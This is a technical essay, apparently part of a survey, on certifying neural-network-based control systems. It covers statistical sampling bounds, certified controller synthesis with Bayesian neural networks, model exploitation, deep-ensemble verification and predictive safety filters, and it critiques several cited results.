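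Zhang and colleagues average over only the worst outcomes, which can reveal poor performance that a full average hides. They scored a classifier on pictures of clothing with added noise, from −1 (confidently right) to 1 (confidently wrong). Its average score was −0.191 over all outcomes and 0.885 over the worst quarter, each within 0.1, so it was usually right but confidently wrong in its worst quarter. For a closed loop, one could score each run by its smallest distance to an obstacle. Scoring runs only as successes or failures would add nothing, because the worst-quarter average would then follow directly from the failure rate. The method needs large samples, as already seen for the robot arm.

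*Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* (2026), a survey, distinguishes a risk parameter, the tolerated share of violations, from a confidence parameter, the probability that an unlucky sample makes the true risk exceed that share. After 459 runs without a violation, both are 0.01. A certificate from bound propagation needs no confidence parameter if it computes the posterior mass exactly. With sampling, on average up to 1 per cent of certificates issued at 99 per cent confidence may be wrong, and the certificates do not show which ones.

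Rarer failures take more runs to rule out. At 99 per cent confidence, it takes 4,603 runs without a failure to rule out a failure rate of 0.1 per cent or higher, and 4.6 million for a rate of one in a million. Simulating the puck that many times is feasible, but a detailed driving simulator may be too slow.

### Using the same samples twice

The formulas above also assume that nobody used the runs to choose what they test. If someone adjusts a controller until it succeeds in 1,060 particular runs, those runs no longer give an unbiased estimate of its success rate. The scenario approach handles one version of this problem. It fits a solution to randomly drawn constraints and then bounds the probability that a new draw violates it. For a convex problem with $d$ adjustable quantities and a tolerated risk $\alpha$, *From Global to Local* (2026) gives the sample size

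$$M \ge \frac{2}{\alpha}\Big(\ln\frac{1}{\delta} + d\Big).$$

Each adjustable quantity increases the number of samples needed. Zhang and colleagues use a similar formula to enclose the outputs of a digit classifier in a shape with 16 sides. They need 665 samples to claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most 5 per cent of outputs fall outside the shape. If the shape were fixed before sampling, 59 samples would be enough, provided all of their outputs fell inside it.

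The holdout method fits the shape or the controller on some samples and tests it by counting failures on fresh ones, so the resulting bound does not depend on $d$. Dietrich, Devonport and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reachability with Scenario Optimization and the Holdout Method*, found that it gave substantially sharper bounds from fewer samples than existing methods on several numerical examples.

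Instead of simulating whole runs, one can use samples to estimate the transition probabilities of a partitioned model. *Data-Driven Yet Formal Policy Synthesis for Stochastic Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2025) compares two ways of doing this on reach-avoid problems such as a pendulum, and Clopper–Pearson intervals were tighter than scenario intervals. With fewer samples, more probability goes to a terminal sink state at every transition, and this loss accumulates, whereas an estimate from counting whole runs incurs sampling error only once.

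### Finding every reachable state by sampling

Dietrich and colleagues argue that any method of making the bounds hold with certainty for every state needs extra assumptions about the dynamics and a number of samples that grows exponentially with the state dimension.

Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026) prove a related result in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* for deterministic dynamics, which may include a controller, with only the starting state drawn at random. They estimate the set of states that the system can occupy at time $T$. An estimate guaranteed to miss at most 1 per cent of the probability can still miss a thin branch far from everything else, and that branch may run through an obstacle. They therefore require every reachable state to lie within a distance $r$ of the estimated set, and every point of the estimate to lie within $r$ of a reachable state.

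This is possible only if the starting set has no arbitrarily thin parts, the sampling reaches all of it, and the dynamics have a Lipschitz constant $L$, so that neighbouring trajectories separate by at most a factor $e^{LT}$. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of samples then grows like

$$\left(\frac{e^{LT}}{r}\right)^n,$$

where $n$ is the state dimension. For independent samples, no estimator can avoid this growth in the worst case. Suppose $r$ is a tenth of the radius of a ball with the starting set's volume, and $LT = 1$. By their lower bound, any estimator that uses fewer than about 67,000 samples in four dimensions has a failure probability above 1 per cent on at least one admissible system. In eight dimensions the number is 2.3 billion.

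Liu and colleagues also simulated robot arms with two, three and four links under a tracking controller, which gives 4, 6 and 8 state dimensions. The rates at which the error fell imply that halving it takes about 12, 27 and 65 times as many uniform samples. A method that searches for informative starting states lowers these factors to about 7, 13 and 23. Their lower bound doesn't cover such adaptive sampling, but the factor still rises with the dimension.

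All of this is consistent with Hoeffding's formula, because a success rate is a single number that can be estimated without finding every state the system can reach.

### Verifying each drawn network over a region

Covering every starting state requires a proof, but the weights can still be sampled. The hybrid method draws a weight vector at random from the posterior, which defines an ordinary network with fixed weights. A deterministic verifier then tries to prove that the closed loop with this network succeeds from every state in a chosen region $X_0$. After many draws, the fraction of networks that pass gives a statistical lower bound on the posterior probability that the closed loop is safe from every state in $X_0$.

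*Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks* introduced this combination for classifiers, without a closed loop. For each sampled network, a verifier checks whether any permitted change to an image alters the output too much. Cardelli and colleagues allowed an error of 0.075 with a 7.5 per cent chance of exceeding it, for which Hoeffding's formula gives 292 draws. Each draw requires a verification, so they recompute the required number after every draw using a bound by Massart, which needs fewer draws when the probability is close to 0 or 1. They need 171 draws if the interval estimate lies entirely below 0.1, and 181 if it lies entirely above 0.9.

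The number of draws doesn't depend on the network's size, but the verifier's running time and precision do. In their experiments, the verifier could handle changes to only one small feature of a digit for a network with 512 hidden units. For larger tests, including a traffic-sign network with 4.3 million weights, they replaced the verifier with attacks that search for a harmful change. A failed attack doesn't prove that no harmful change exists, so those estimates can exceed the true robustness by more than 0.075.

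The method suits per-trajectory sampling because a single weight vector defines a complete closed loop. Let $m$ be the posterior mass of the weight vectors for which the verifier proves success from all of $X_0$, provided that the noise stays within its band. With the earlier notation, the noise does so in all $n$ coordinates for $N$ steps with probability $\eta^{nN}$, and therefore

$$P_{\text{traj}}(x_0) \ge \eta^{nN}\, m \qquad \text{for every } x_0 \in X_0.$$

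For the puck with $N = 20$ and $\eta = 0.9999$, the first factor, which accounts for noise, is 0.992. If 459 drawn networks all pass, $m$ is at least 0.99 with 99 per cent confidence, and the bound is 0.982 for every starting state in the region at once. Drawing a noise sequence with each weight vector and verifying the loop under that sequence removes the noise factor. If all 459 pairs pass, the bound is 0.99 at the same confidence.

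Under per-step sampling, these checks are not enough, because a run that switches between two safe networks can still fail. One would have to draw a separate weight vector for each of the $N$ steps and verify the loop that uses them in that order. Each sequence counts as one draw, so the same statistical analysis applies.

The verifier has to keep its bounds from growing too wide over many steps. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents a candidate called CLIPPER. It unrolls the loop over the whole horizon into one computational graph and bounds it with linear functions, which preserves the connection between a state and earlier states. Where the bounds are too loose, it splits the range of a state variable or a neuron and recomputes them. Its specification requires the system to reach the goal and avoid unsafe states until the end of the horizon, so a pass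 also establishes reach-avoid as defined here. Akinwande and colleagues built it for neural controllers and dynamics given by equations in which the action enters linearly. A BNN model passes the action through its hidden layer, so CLIPPER would need some adaptation.

If the verifier runs out of time on a network, counting that network as a failure keeps the lower bound valid. As with cells, requiring one network to work for the whole region lowers the bound, but smaller regions lower it less. For 10,000 regional statements to hold jointly with 99 per cent confidence, each needs 99.9999 per cent confidence, which raises the number of clean draws from 459 to 1,375. The same draws can serve all regions, but the verifier has to check every network on every region. At one core-hour per network, a single region would take 459 core-hours, compared with 540 for the puck's certificate over all cells.

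| | Interval methods | Plain sampling | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting states | Every state in each cell | One state, or an average over a distribution | Every state in a chosen region |
| Guarantee | Certain for the stated posterior, if the posterior mass is exact | Holds with a stated confidence | Holds with a stated confidence |
| Dependence on dimension | Number of cells grows exponentially with state dimension; boxes lose mass as weights are added | None in the number of runs | None in the number of draws; verification gets harder with more state dimensions and larger networks |
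| Cost | 6 hours on 90 logical cores for the puck over 50 steps | 459 to 26,492 simulated runs for the 99 per cent targets of 1 to 5 per cent | One closed-loop verification per draw, with at least 459 draws for a 1 per cent target |
| Weight sampling | Per-step | Either | Per-trajectory; per-step if each draw is a sequence of weight vectors |

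## Choosing a controller that raises the certified probability

The backward recursion can build a controller as well as certify one. When it reaches a cell at step $k$, it already has the bounds for step $k+1$, so one can compute the cell's bound under each available action and keep the action with the highest bound.

### Maximally certified controllers

Wicker and colleagues call a controller $\pi^*$ maximally certified if no other controller has a higher bound in any cell:

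$$K_0^{\pi^*}(q) = \sup_\pi K_0^\pi(q) \qquad \text{for every cell } q.$$

Their theorem says how to find one. Let $R(q,k,u,i)$ be $\eta^n$ times the posterior mass of $H_i$ when the controller takes action $u$ in cell $q$. Goal cells have the value 1, and every other permitted cell gets

$$K_k^*(q) = \sup_{u} \sum_{i=1}^{n_p} v_{i-1}\, R(q,k,u,i).$$

The controller that takes the maximising action in each cell at each step is then maximally certified, and its reach-avoid probability is at least $K_0^*$.

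The printed formula uses the upper bin edge $v_i$ where it should use the lower edge $v_{i-1}$, which would make the bound invalid. With ten bins of equal width, a cell from which every action leads into an obstacle would get a bound of $0.1\,\eta^n$ instead of 0.

The lower edge makes the bound valid, but the claim that the controller is the best one also requires that raising a later cell's bound never lowers an earlier cell's bound. The bins can violate this. Suppose a landing region covers two cells that both have a bound of 0.55, so its weight vector contributes 0.5. If a better action raises one cell's bound to 0.95, the region spans two bins and the weight vector contributes nothing. Crediting each weight vector with the lowest bound among the cells in its landing region avoids the problem.

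The controller with the highest bound need not have the highest probability of success. With $\eta = 0.99$, each step multiplies the puck's bound by 0.961. A ten-step route that is safe under every network has a bound of at most 0.669. An eight-step route can have a bound of 0.674 even if networks with 7 per cent of the posterior probability predict a collision at one of its steps, so the recursion selects the riskier route. With $\eta = 0.9999$, two extra steps lower the bound by less than 0.1 per cent, so the recursion selects the safe route.

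### Searching 100 actions

In the extended study, Wicker and colleagues cover the square of possible pushes with 100 candidates. For each candidate, they draw 250 weight vectors, compute the box of states in which the cell can land under each vector, and take the lowest $K_{k+1}^*$ in that box. They average these values over the 250 draws to score the candidate, then choose the highest-scoring candidate as the action for that cell and step. This takes 25,000 passes through the network per cell and step.

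The score uses the worst landing cell, so it doesn't have the problem with bins. But it omits $\eta^n$ and is only an estimate. Picking the highest of 100 estimates also tends to select one that is too high by chance. Suppose that under every push, 90 per cent of the posterior lands in cells of value 1 and the rest in cells of value 0. All 100 pushes then have a true score of 0.9, but if their sampling errors are independent, the highest estimate will be around 0.945 on average. The certificate therefore has to come from a separate run of Algorithm 1 on the finished controller. If the posterior is HMC's list of 500 networks, evaluating all 500 also removes the sampling error for that list.

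A coarse grid of actions can miss a better action, but the bound is still valid. The larger problem is that the number of candidates grows exponentially with the number of controls. With ten values per control, there are 100 combinations for the puck, which has two controls, and a million for a machine with six.

### Training a network as the controller

For larger action spaces, one can train a neural network to choose the actions. In 2021, Wicker and colleagues used gradient methods to train one to raise both the reward and the lower bound. They note that this is not guaranteed to find a maximally certified controller, although it improved the bound considerably around the controller they started from.

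The extended study trains a separate network for each time step, working backwards and starting each from the network for the step after it. Let $A$ be the set of states whose bound at step $k+1$ is at least a threshold $p_t$, and $B$ the set whose bound is at most $1-p_t$. Let $m(x)$ be the average next state that a sample of networks from the posterior predicts. With $d$ for distance, the loss is

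$$L(x) = \alpha\, d\big(m(x), A\big) - (1-\alpha)\, d\big(m(x), B\big), \qquad \alpha = 0.25.$$

Minimising it moves the predicted state towards $A$ and away from $B$, with three times as much weight on staying away from $B$. (The printed version has a sum over networks where it needs an average. Its signs are also reversed, which would suit maximising, whereas the robust version below only makes sense for minimising.)

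The robust loss replaces $L(x)$ with its largest value over all states within a distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, so that the action also works for nearby states. Interval bounds give a differentiable upper limit on this value for training.

The loss as printed depends only on the average prediction, $m(x)$. In the earlier example of a gap between two posts, $m(x)$ lies in the gap although every network predicts a collision, so training does nothing to avoid the action. The certificate remains valid, because Algorithm 1 would still give such an action a low bound after training.

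### Results on the three obstacle layouts

Wicker and colleagues compared the controllers learned from data with those from the search over 100 actions, using the same BNN for both.

| Layout | Controller | Simulated success | Average lower bound | Share of cells with a bound above 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| v1 | Learned | 0.789 | 0.212 | 0.639 |
| v1 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.789 | 0.808 |
| v2 | Learned | 0.805 | 0.192 | 0.484 |
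| v2 | Synthesised | 0.94 | 0.597 | 0.624 |
| Zigzag | Learned | 0.815 | 0.189 | 0.193 |
| Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.710 | 0.910 |

The average bound rose by a factor of three to four on every layout, but for different reasons. Dividing the average bound by the share of cells above 0 gives the average among those cells. On v1 it rose from 0.33 to 0.98 and on v2 from 0.40 to 0.96, so most of the gain came from cells that already had some guarantee. On Zigzag it fell from 0.98 to 0.78 while the share of such cells grew almost fivefold. There the search mainly found workable actions for cells that had no guarantee before. (Some of these averages are above the ceiling that $\eta = 0.99$ allows outside the goal, so the change between controllers is more informative than the levels.)

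Success in simulation improved too. Wicker and colleagues suggest this is because the original training only penalised going through an obstacle, and progress towards the goal could outweigh that penalty, whereas the search gives no credit for a collision.

The difference between 0.94 and 0.789 on v1 doesn't measure how loose the bound is, because the pictured runs start from one initial state and the bound is averaged over the whole state space.

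The study is also inconsistent about whether the 500 runs behind each success rate used the BNN or the true equations of motion. The main text describes the pictured runs of both controllers as simulations on the BNN, but the caption for the synthesised controllers places their runs in the real environment. The table says only that the trajectories were simulated. The printed equations for the puck have no noise and the controller is deterministic, so under those equations every run from the same state would end the same way and the success rate would be 0 or 1. A rate of 0.789 requires randomness, which could come from the BNN, from varying starting states or from noise that the printed equations leave out. The rate therefore suggests, but does not prove, that the runs used the BNN.

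If the runs used the true dynamics, the column is evidence that the new controllers also do better on the system itself, but runs on the BNN would show only that they do better on the model the search used to choose them.

### The 2021 bounds against simulation

The 2021 comparison is clearer because Wicker and colleagues state that they simulated the learned model. They started the runs from random states near the goal and averaged the lower bound over the cells containing those states.

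| Task | Controller | Simulated success | Average lower bound | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puck, no obstacle | Learned | 0.738 | 0.444 | 0.294 |
| Puck, no obstacle | Synthesised | 0.986 | 0.960 | 0.027 |
| 2D car, Zigzag | Learned | 1.00 | 0.786 | 0.214 |
| 2D car, Zigzag | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.855 | 0.145 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacle | Learned | 1.00 | 0.668 | 0.332 |
| Hovercraft, no obstacle | Synthesised | 1.00 | 0.971 | 0.029 |

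Both columns concern the same model and the same region of starting states, so the gap between them measures how conservative the bound is, apart from sampling error. For the puck and the hovercraft, this gap nearly disappeared after synthesis. The puck's learned controller had also failed to push hard enough in one direction under certain conditions, and the synthesised actions corrected this.

The sampling error isn't negligible. Wicker and colleagues report 100 runs per estimate, and 100 successes in a row establish a success probability of at least 0.955 with 99 per cent confidence. The hovercraft's gap of 0.029 could therefore be zero, but the car's gap of 0.145 is too large for chance alone. (A success rate of 0.738 can't come from exactly 100 runs, so the puck's estimates presumably average several batches.)

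These comparisons don't show whether the model is right. If every network in the posterior had the same wrong friction coefficient, the simulations and the bound would both contain that error, and the gap between them could be just as small.

### Does the search exploit errors in the model?

The theorem holds for every controller at once, so choosing the one with the highest $K$ does not invalidate its bound under the model. But because of model error, a controller's success probability under the model differs from its success rate on the real puck. A search for the highest $K$ tends to pick controllers whose success the model overestimates. This is the same effect as with the 100 noisy scores, except that more draws do not reduce it.

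The reinforcement learning literature calls this model exploitation, and *RENEW* (2026) describes it as the central vulnerability of methods that optimise a controller on learned dynamics. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) formally defines two models as exploitable if they rank some pair of controllers in opposite orders. It proves that, for the set of all controllers that may change over time, any two models are exploitable unless they rank all controllers identically or one gives every controller the same value. Maximally certified controllers do change over time. But the proof concerns finite state spaces and discounted rewards, and it shows only that a misranked pair exists, not that a search will end up with a bad controller or how bad that controller would be.

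Defenders of the certified approach can reply that the bound penalises actions whose predicted outcomes vary across the posterior. Suppose a short route crosses a region with few recorded transitions, and the puck gets through safely under only 70 per cent of the posterior. A longer route stays where data are plentiful, and is safe under 98 per cent. A search using only the average network might take the short route, whereas the bound favours the long one, provided $\eta$ is close enough to 1 that the extra steps lower the bound only slightly. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of learning from fixed data sets, reports that earlier work dealt with model exploitation mainly in this way, by estimating epistemic uncertainty.

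I think this is a good reply to errors that the posterior represents, but it fails when the networks agree on something false.

Suppose every network overstates the effect of a push by 20 per cent. The networks then predict that a puck at speed 0.5 stops within 0.49 units, while the real one needs 0.55. A controller that starts to brake 0.5 units before an obstacle counts as safe under every network, but the real puck hits the obstacle. An overconfident posterior causes a milder version of the same failure, because its networks disagree too little and the bound is therefore too high.

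The search also does not penalise small disagreements between networks at each step. Networks that predict slightly different positions for the puck get the same credit as long as the cells at those positions have the same value. As in the drift example, such errors can add up in a real machine but largely cancel when a new network is sampled at each step, so nothing in the search discourages controllers that are vulnerable to accumulated error.

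A new controller may also visit states that the old one never reached. Wicker and colleagues did not update the BNN after synthesis, so the model had no data from the new controller's runs. They acknowledge that some synthesised actions look odd in places the puck did not fully explore during learning, such as the lower triangles of Zigzag. One remedy is to run the new controller under supervision, refit the model on the new transitions and compute a new bound.

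Other experiments suggest that exploitation is not always severe. *When to Trust Your Model* (2019) found that a trained controller's returns on the learned model were highly correlated with its returns in the actual Hopper simulation, and attributes this to training on short runs of the learned model. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns when swinging up a two-link pendulum, and credits the short prediction horizon and replanning at every step. A maximally certified controller also reacts to the observed state, but it follows a fixed table of actions rather than replanning, and its certificate may cover 50 steps. Predicted and actual returns can also agree closely on average even if the model predicts rare collisions poorly.

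A direct test would be easy for the puck because its true equations of motion are known. One could use them to simulate the learned and the synthesised controllers from starting states in every cell, then compare the success rates with $K$. Cells where the bound is high but the simulated puck repeatedly fails would show where the search had exploited errors in the model.

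## Using the members of a deep ensemble as candidate plant models

A controller that exploits the errors of one learned model may fail on another model trained on the same data, so it makes sense to verify the finished controller against several models, such as the members of a deep ensemble. Each member has fixed weights, like the networks sampled by HMC, so the verifier doesn't need weight boxes.

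Tools for checking a single model have existed for several years. Julian and Kochenderfer (2019), in *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers*, combined network verification with reachability analysis to enclose all the states a loop can enter over several steps. They tested the method on an aircraft collision-avoidance problem and on a benchmark in which a car must climb a hill. Their loops use a neural network as the controller and a bounded model of the plant. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) concerns loops in which the dynamics are also a neural network. Checking an ensemble of five models would mean running such a tool five times.

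### What one can prove about five networks

One possible result is safety for every member, meaning that the loop succeeds with each of the five when that member governs the whole run. A weaker result is safety for a stated fraction, such as four of the five. If each member has probability 1/5, this gives a lower bound of 0.8 on $P_{\text{traj}}$, apart from noise. The strongest result is safety under switching, where the loop succeeds even if the governing member changes at every step, in any order. Over 20 steps, there are five ways to keep the member fixed and about 95 trillion ways to switch. Safety for every member covers only TS∞, while safety under switching also covers the random redraws of TS1.

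Safety for every member doesn't imply safety under switching. A contrived example has a state with two coordinates, no noise and two members:

$$f^1(p,q) = (2q,\, 0), \qquad f^2(p,q) = (0,\, 2p).$$

If either member governs the whole run, the state is zero after two steps. If they alternate, starting with $f^2$ from the state $(0.1, 0)$, the larger coordinate doubles at every step and reaches 1.6 after four. If the unsafe set begins at 1, the loop is therefore safe under either member alone but unsafe under switching.

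In other systems switching makes no difference. In the drift example, $x_{k+1} = x_k + w$, the state moves furthest to the right when every step uses the member with the largest $w$, which involves no switching.

### Computing safety under switching

Let $S_k$ be the set of states that the system may occupy at step $k$. To allow for switching, one applies every member to the whole set and takes the union of the results:

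$$S_{k+1} = \bigcup_{m=1}^{5} \big\{ f^m(x, \pi_k(x)) + \gamma \;:\; x \in S_k,\ \gamma \in [-\epsilon,\epsilon]^n \big\}.$$

If no $S_k$ contains an unsafe state, the loop stays safe under every switching sequence as long as the noise stays within its band. But the number of pieces grows by a factor of five per step and reaches 9.8 million after ten steps. One can record which cells of a partition the pieces touch, which limits the count to the number of cells, or replace the union with a single convex shape that contains it (a hull).

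The hull takes less computation but contains states that no member predicts. If three members predict that the puck passes an obstacle on the left and two predict that it passes on the right, the hull covers the obstacle and the proof fails, even though all five predictions are safe.

For probabilities, one can change the backward recursion instead. Let $p_m$ be the distribution of the next state under member $m$, and define $W_N = \mathbf{1}_G$ and

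$$W_k(x) = \mathbf{1}_G(x) + \mathbf{1}_S(x)\, \min_{m} \int W_{k+1}(\bar x)\, p_m\big(\bar x \mid x, \pi_k(x)\big)\, d\bar x.$$

If this recursion averaged over $m$ instead of taking the minimum, it would be the exact recursion of Wicker and colleagues for a posterior that gives each member probability 1/5. Taking the minimum makes $W_0$ a lower bound for every rule by which the active member might change, including the rule that it never changes, so $W_0$ is also a lower bound on $P_{\text{traj}}$ for the equally weighted ensemble. The per-step average doesn't guarantee this bound, and the minimum guarantees it without adding the weights to the state.

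This recursion solves a robust Markov decision process, in which each state has a set of possible transition laws instead of one known law. The standard solution method assumes rectangularity, meaning that an opponent picks the worst law at each state independently of its choices at other states. Here the controller is fixed, so only the opponent has a choice. To choose a controller as well, one would take the minimum over members separately for each action and then pick the action with the highest minimum.

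Rectangularity can make the safety bound much more conservative. Suppose the puck has to pass through five cells in a row. Under each member, it has a 0.99 chance of getting through each of four cells but only a 0.9 chance of getting through the remaining one, and this weak cell is different for each member.

| Which member governs the motion | Probability of success |
|---|---|
| One member for the whole run (any of the five) | 0.865 |
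| A member drawn at random at every step | 0.868 |
| The worst member at every step | 0.590 |

No member is weak in all five cells, but the opponent can combine the five weaknesses.

The low figure may still be the relevant one, since the real plant is unlikely to match any of the five networks. It may behave like one member on a dry part of the table and like another on a sticky part, and the worst-case recursion covers such a plant. A hull also covers every plant whose next state always lies between the members' predictions, because it includes the extra states that made it wasteful.

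*Providing Safety Assurances for Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2024) describes a framework of this kind, which uses an ensemble's mean prediction as the nominal model and the variation between members to bound the model's error at each state. The resulting controller keeps the real system safe if the real error lies within those bounds at every state. Five networks give a rather narrow range, however. Even if the true dynamics were a sixth draw from the same training procedure, any given coordinate of the next state would lie outside the range of the other five with probability 1/3.

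### How much a clean sweep supports

Suppose a verifier passes all five members. One can treat them as independent draws from the training procedure, with the data set and architecture fixed and the initial weights and the order of the data random. Let $q$ be the share of networks from this procedure for which the loop is unsafe. All five pass with probability $(1-q)^5$, which is below 0.05 once $q$ exceeds

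$$1 - 0.05^{1/5} = 0.45.$$

So at 95 per cent confidence, the clean sweep shows only that at most 45 per cent of such networks are unsafe.

| Members verified, all safe | Largest unsafe share at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 7 | 35% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one of the five fails, the limit rises to 66 per cent. Safety for four of the five members therefore implies very little about the procedure.

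Separately trained networks can differ a lot, so the result of testing only one can depend heavily on which one is tested. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) trained five networks to estimate how safe a state is, not to model the plant, and tried each as a safety filter. In 50 trials each, the system violated its constraints in 22 per cent of runs with one member and in 2 per cent with another, compared with 46 per cent with no filter.

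As with simulated runs, the members must not have been used in choosing the controller, so one would have to train new ones for the check. Training 59 small networks is fairly easy, and the 59 closed-loop verifications would probably take more computation.

The larger limitation is that $q$ describes networks the procedure could produce, and the true dynamics need not resemble any of them. All members have the same architecture and learn from the same recordings. If the camera that tracked the puck overstated every distance by 2 per cent, every member would learn the overstated distances. If the friction depends on a temperature that nobody recorded, no member can represent the dependence. Adding members drives the bound on $q$ towards zero without correcting such errors, and the members' agreement then makes the model look more trustworthy than it is.

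### The ensemble as an approximate posterior

Safety for every member and safety under switching do not use probabilities for the members, so neither depends on whether the ensemble approximates a posterior. The approximation matters when someone reads "four of five" as a probability of 0.8 or uses the members' disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed deep ensembles as a simple alternative to Bayesian neural networks, whereas *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) lists them among Bayesian neural network architectures. A model with two weights illustrates the case for each view.

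Let $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with a standard normal prior on both weights and one exact measurement, $y = 1$ at $x = (1, 0)$. The posterior fixes $w_1$ at 1 and leaves $w_2$ standard normal, because the measurement contains no information about $w_2$. Suppose we train an ensemble by gradient descent, starting each member from a random draw from the prior. Training moves $w_1$ to 1 and leaves $w_2$ unchanged. The trained members are therefore exact draws from the posterior, and their predictions differ only when $x_2$ is nonzero, since the data do not determine $w_2$.

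The correspondence no longer holds when the measurement has noise. With a noise variance of 1, the posterior for $w_1$ is normal with mean 0.5 and variance 0.5, but every trained member still has $w_1 = 1$. If training adds a penalty on large weights (weight decay) that matches the prior, every member ends at $w = (0.5, 0)$ whatever its starting point, so the ensemble has no spread.

A real network has many separate minima, so the ensemble members don't collapse to one point in this way. But each member still represents its minimum by a single weight vector and leaves out nearby weights that fit the noisy data almost as well. This missing spread is dangerous for a certificate because it shrinks the hull and raises the fraction of safe members.

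### A predictive safety filter for ensembles

A predictive safety filter checks a learning controller's actions at run time. Before each action, it searches for a sequence of $N$ actions that keeps the predicted states within the constraints and leads to a terminal set, where a known controller can hold the system indefinitely. It picks the qualifying sequence whose first action is closest to the one the learning controller proposed. The system carries out this first action, and the search starts again from the new state.

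UPSi, the filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues propose, predicts with an ensemble of five. In one dimension, with member means $\mu_m$ and noise variances $\sigma_m^2$, it first combines the members into a single model:

$$\frac{1}{\bar\sigma^2} = \frac15\sum_m \frac{1}{\sigma_m^2}, \qquad \bar\mu = \bar\sigma^2 \cdot \frac15\sum_m \frac{\mu_m}{\sigma_m^2}, \qquad s^2 = \frac15\sum_m (\mu_m - \bar\mu)^2.$$

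A member that reports less noise gets more weight in $\bar\mu$, and $s^2$ measures disagreement. UPSi then encloses the possible future states in a tube around the path that $\bar\mu$ predicts. The tube begins as a point, and its half-width $r$ grows by

$$r_{k+1} = |F_k|\, r_k + \sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\bar\sigma_k + e_k.$$

$F_k$ is the factor by which the linearised loop multiplies a deviation, $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ is the assumed limit on the noise, in standard deviations, and $e_k$ bounds the error from linearising. In more than one dimension, the intervals become ellipsoids.

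Disagreement doesn't appear in this formula, so the members' differences don't widen the tube. UPSi instead uses them to restrict where it may use the model. It computes the ratio $\bar\sigma^2/(\bar\sigma^2 + s^2)$ for each coordinate and averages the ratios. The *certain set* contains the states and actions for which this average is at least a threshold $\xi$, and the whole tube has to stay inside that set.

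The theorem guarantees that the tube contains every state the real system can reach under noise within the assumed limit, provided that inside the certain set no member underestimates the noise and the model's bias is negligible. It also requires limits on how sharply the dynamics and the noise level change between neighbouring states. With further assumptions, including a safe initial controller, the system satisfies its constraints at all times. The assumption about bias matters most, because it makes $\bar\mu$ the true mean motion wherever the members agree. UPSi therefore certifies one combined model rather than each member individually.

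Frauenknecht and colleagues tested the theorem on a simulated cart that balances a pole. They trained five members on 30,000 rollouts, treated the theorem's constants as known and assumed that the model stayed within the certain set. All 100,000 simulated trajectories remained inside the tube. This supports the derivation, but the test assumed the conditions that are in doubt for a real system.

For the learning experiments, they simplified the filter, which they acknowledge breaks the formal guarantees. The simplified version omits the linearisation error, requires only the central path to lie in the certain set, and replaces hard constraints with heavy penalties. If it finds no solution, it follows its previous plan and, when that runs out, lets the unfiltered action through. They compared it with XMPSC, the filter from *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*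 (2024), which also uses an ensemble but, by their account, has no safeguard against model exploitation.

| | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| State coordinates | 2 | 4 | 12 |
| Certainty threshold $\xi$ | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Share of the predicted distribution inside the tube | 70% | 95% | 40% |
| Training steps without a solution, UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| Training steps without a solution, XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
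| UPSi solving time, range across runs | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10.0–25.8 s |

Over eight runs per task, UPSi led to fewer constraint violations during training than XMPSC, most clearly on the cart-pole and the drone. The controllers performed about as well as unfiltered ones. In evaluation, UPSi changed between 81 and 100 per cent of the drone's actions, though perhaps often only slightly. It takes 10 seconds or more per action, which is far too slow to fly a real drone.

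The settings in the table also weaken what "certain" means. The filter averages the ratio over coordinates, so eleven ratios of 1 and one of 0 give 0.917, which passes the drone's threshold of 0.9. The members may disagree without limit about one of the drone's coordinates, such as its roll angle, if they agree almost perfectly about the others. The same is true of the cart-pole, where three coordinates out of four give 0.75. A threshold on the lowest ratio would prevent this. The drone's tube also contains only 40 per cent of the states that the model predicts.

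The simplified tube is also less tolerant of bias. In the drift example with noise, suppose the real drift differs from $\bar\mu$ by $\sigma/3$ per step, the largest disagreement that a threshold of 0.9 allows in one dimension. After ten steps the offset is $3.3\sigma$. With a noise limit of 2.58 standard deviations, the full tube extends $26\sigma$ to each side, so the offset hardly matters. The simplified tube extends only $8.1\sigma$ because it adds variances instead of widths. The offset raises the probability that the real state lies outside the simplified tube from 1 to 6 per cent. A threshold of 0.7 allows a larger disagreement, and the probability can then reach 31 per cent.

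Frauenknecht and colleagues found their settings by grid search. In *Learning to Adapt Control Barrier Functions Under Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainty*, Kim, Kee and Panagou set their limit on disagreement by conformal prediction, which derives a threshold from errors on held-out data. But their ensemble predicts how risky a candidate setting of a safety filter is, rather than modeling the plant.

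### Training the filter on the ensemble

The method of Eisele and colleagues, called Dyna-SAuR, avoids the search before every action. It trains a network on simulated runs of a seven-member ensemble to draw a boundary through the space of actions, with the permitted ones on one side. The network earns 1 point per step, discounted by a factor $\beta = 0.99$, as long as the simulated system is safe and the members' disagreement stays below a limit. Leaving that region costs 100 points and ends the run. If the expected total from a state is $Q$, the expected number of steps until failure is at least

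$$\log_{\beta}\!\left(\frac{1 - Q(1-\beta)}{2}\right).$$

A total of 90 out of a possible 100 corresponds to at least 298 steps. In practice $Q$ is the output of a trained network, so the formula gives only an estimate and cannot prove anything about the real system. The chance of an early failure can also be high even when the expected time is long.

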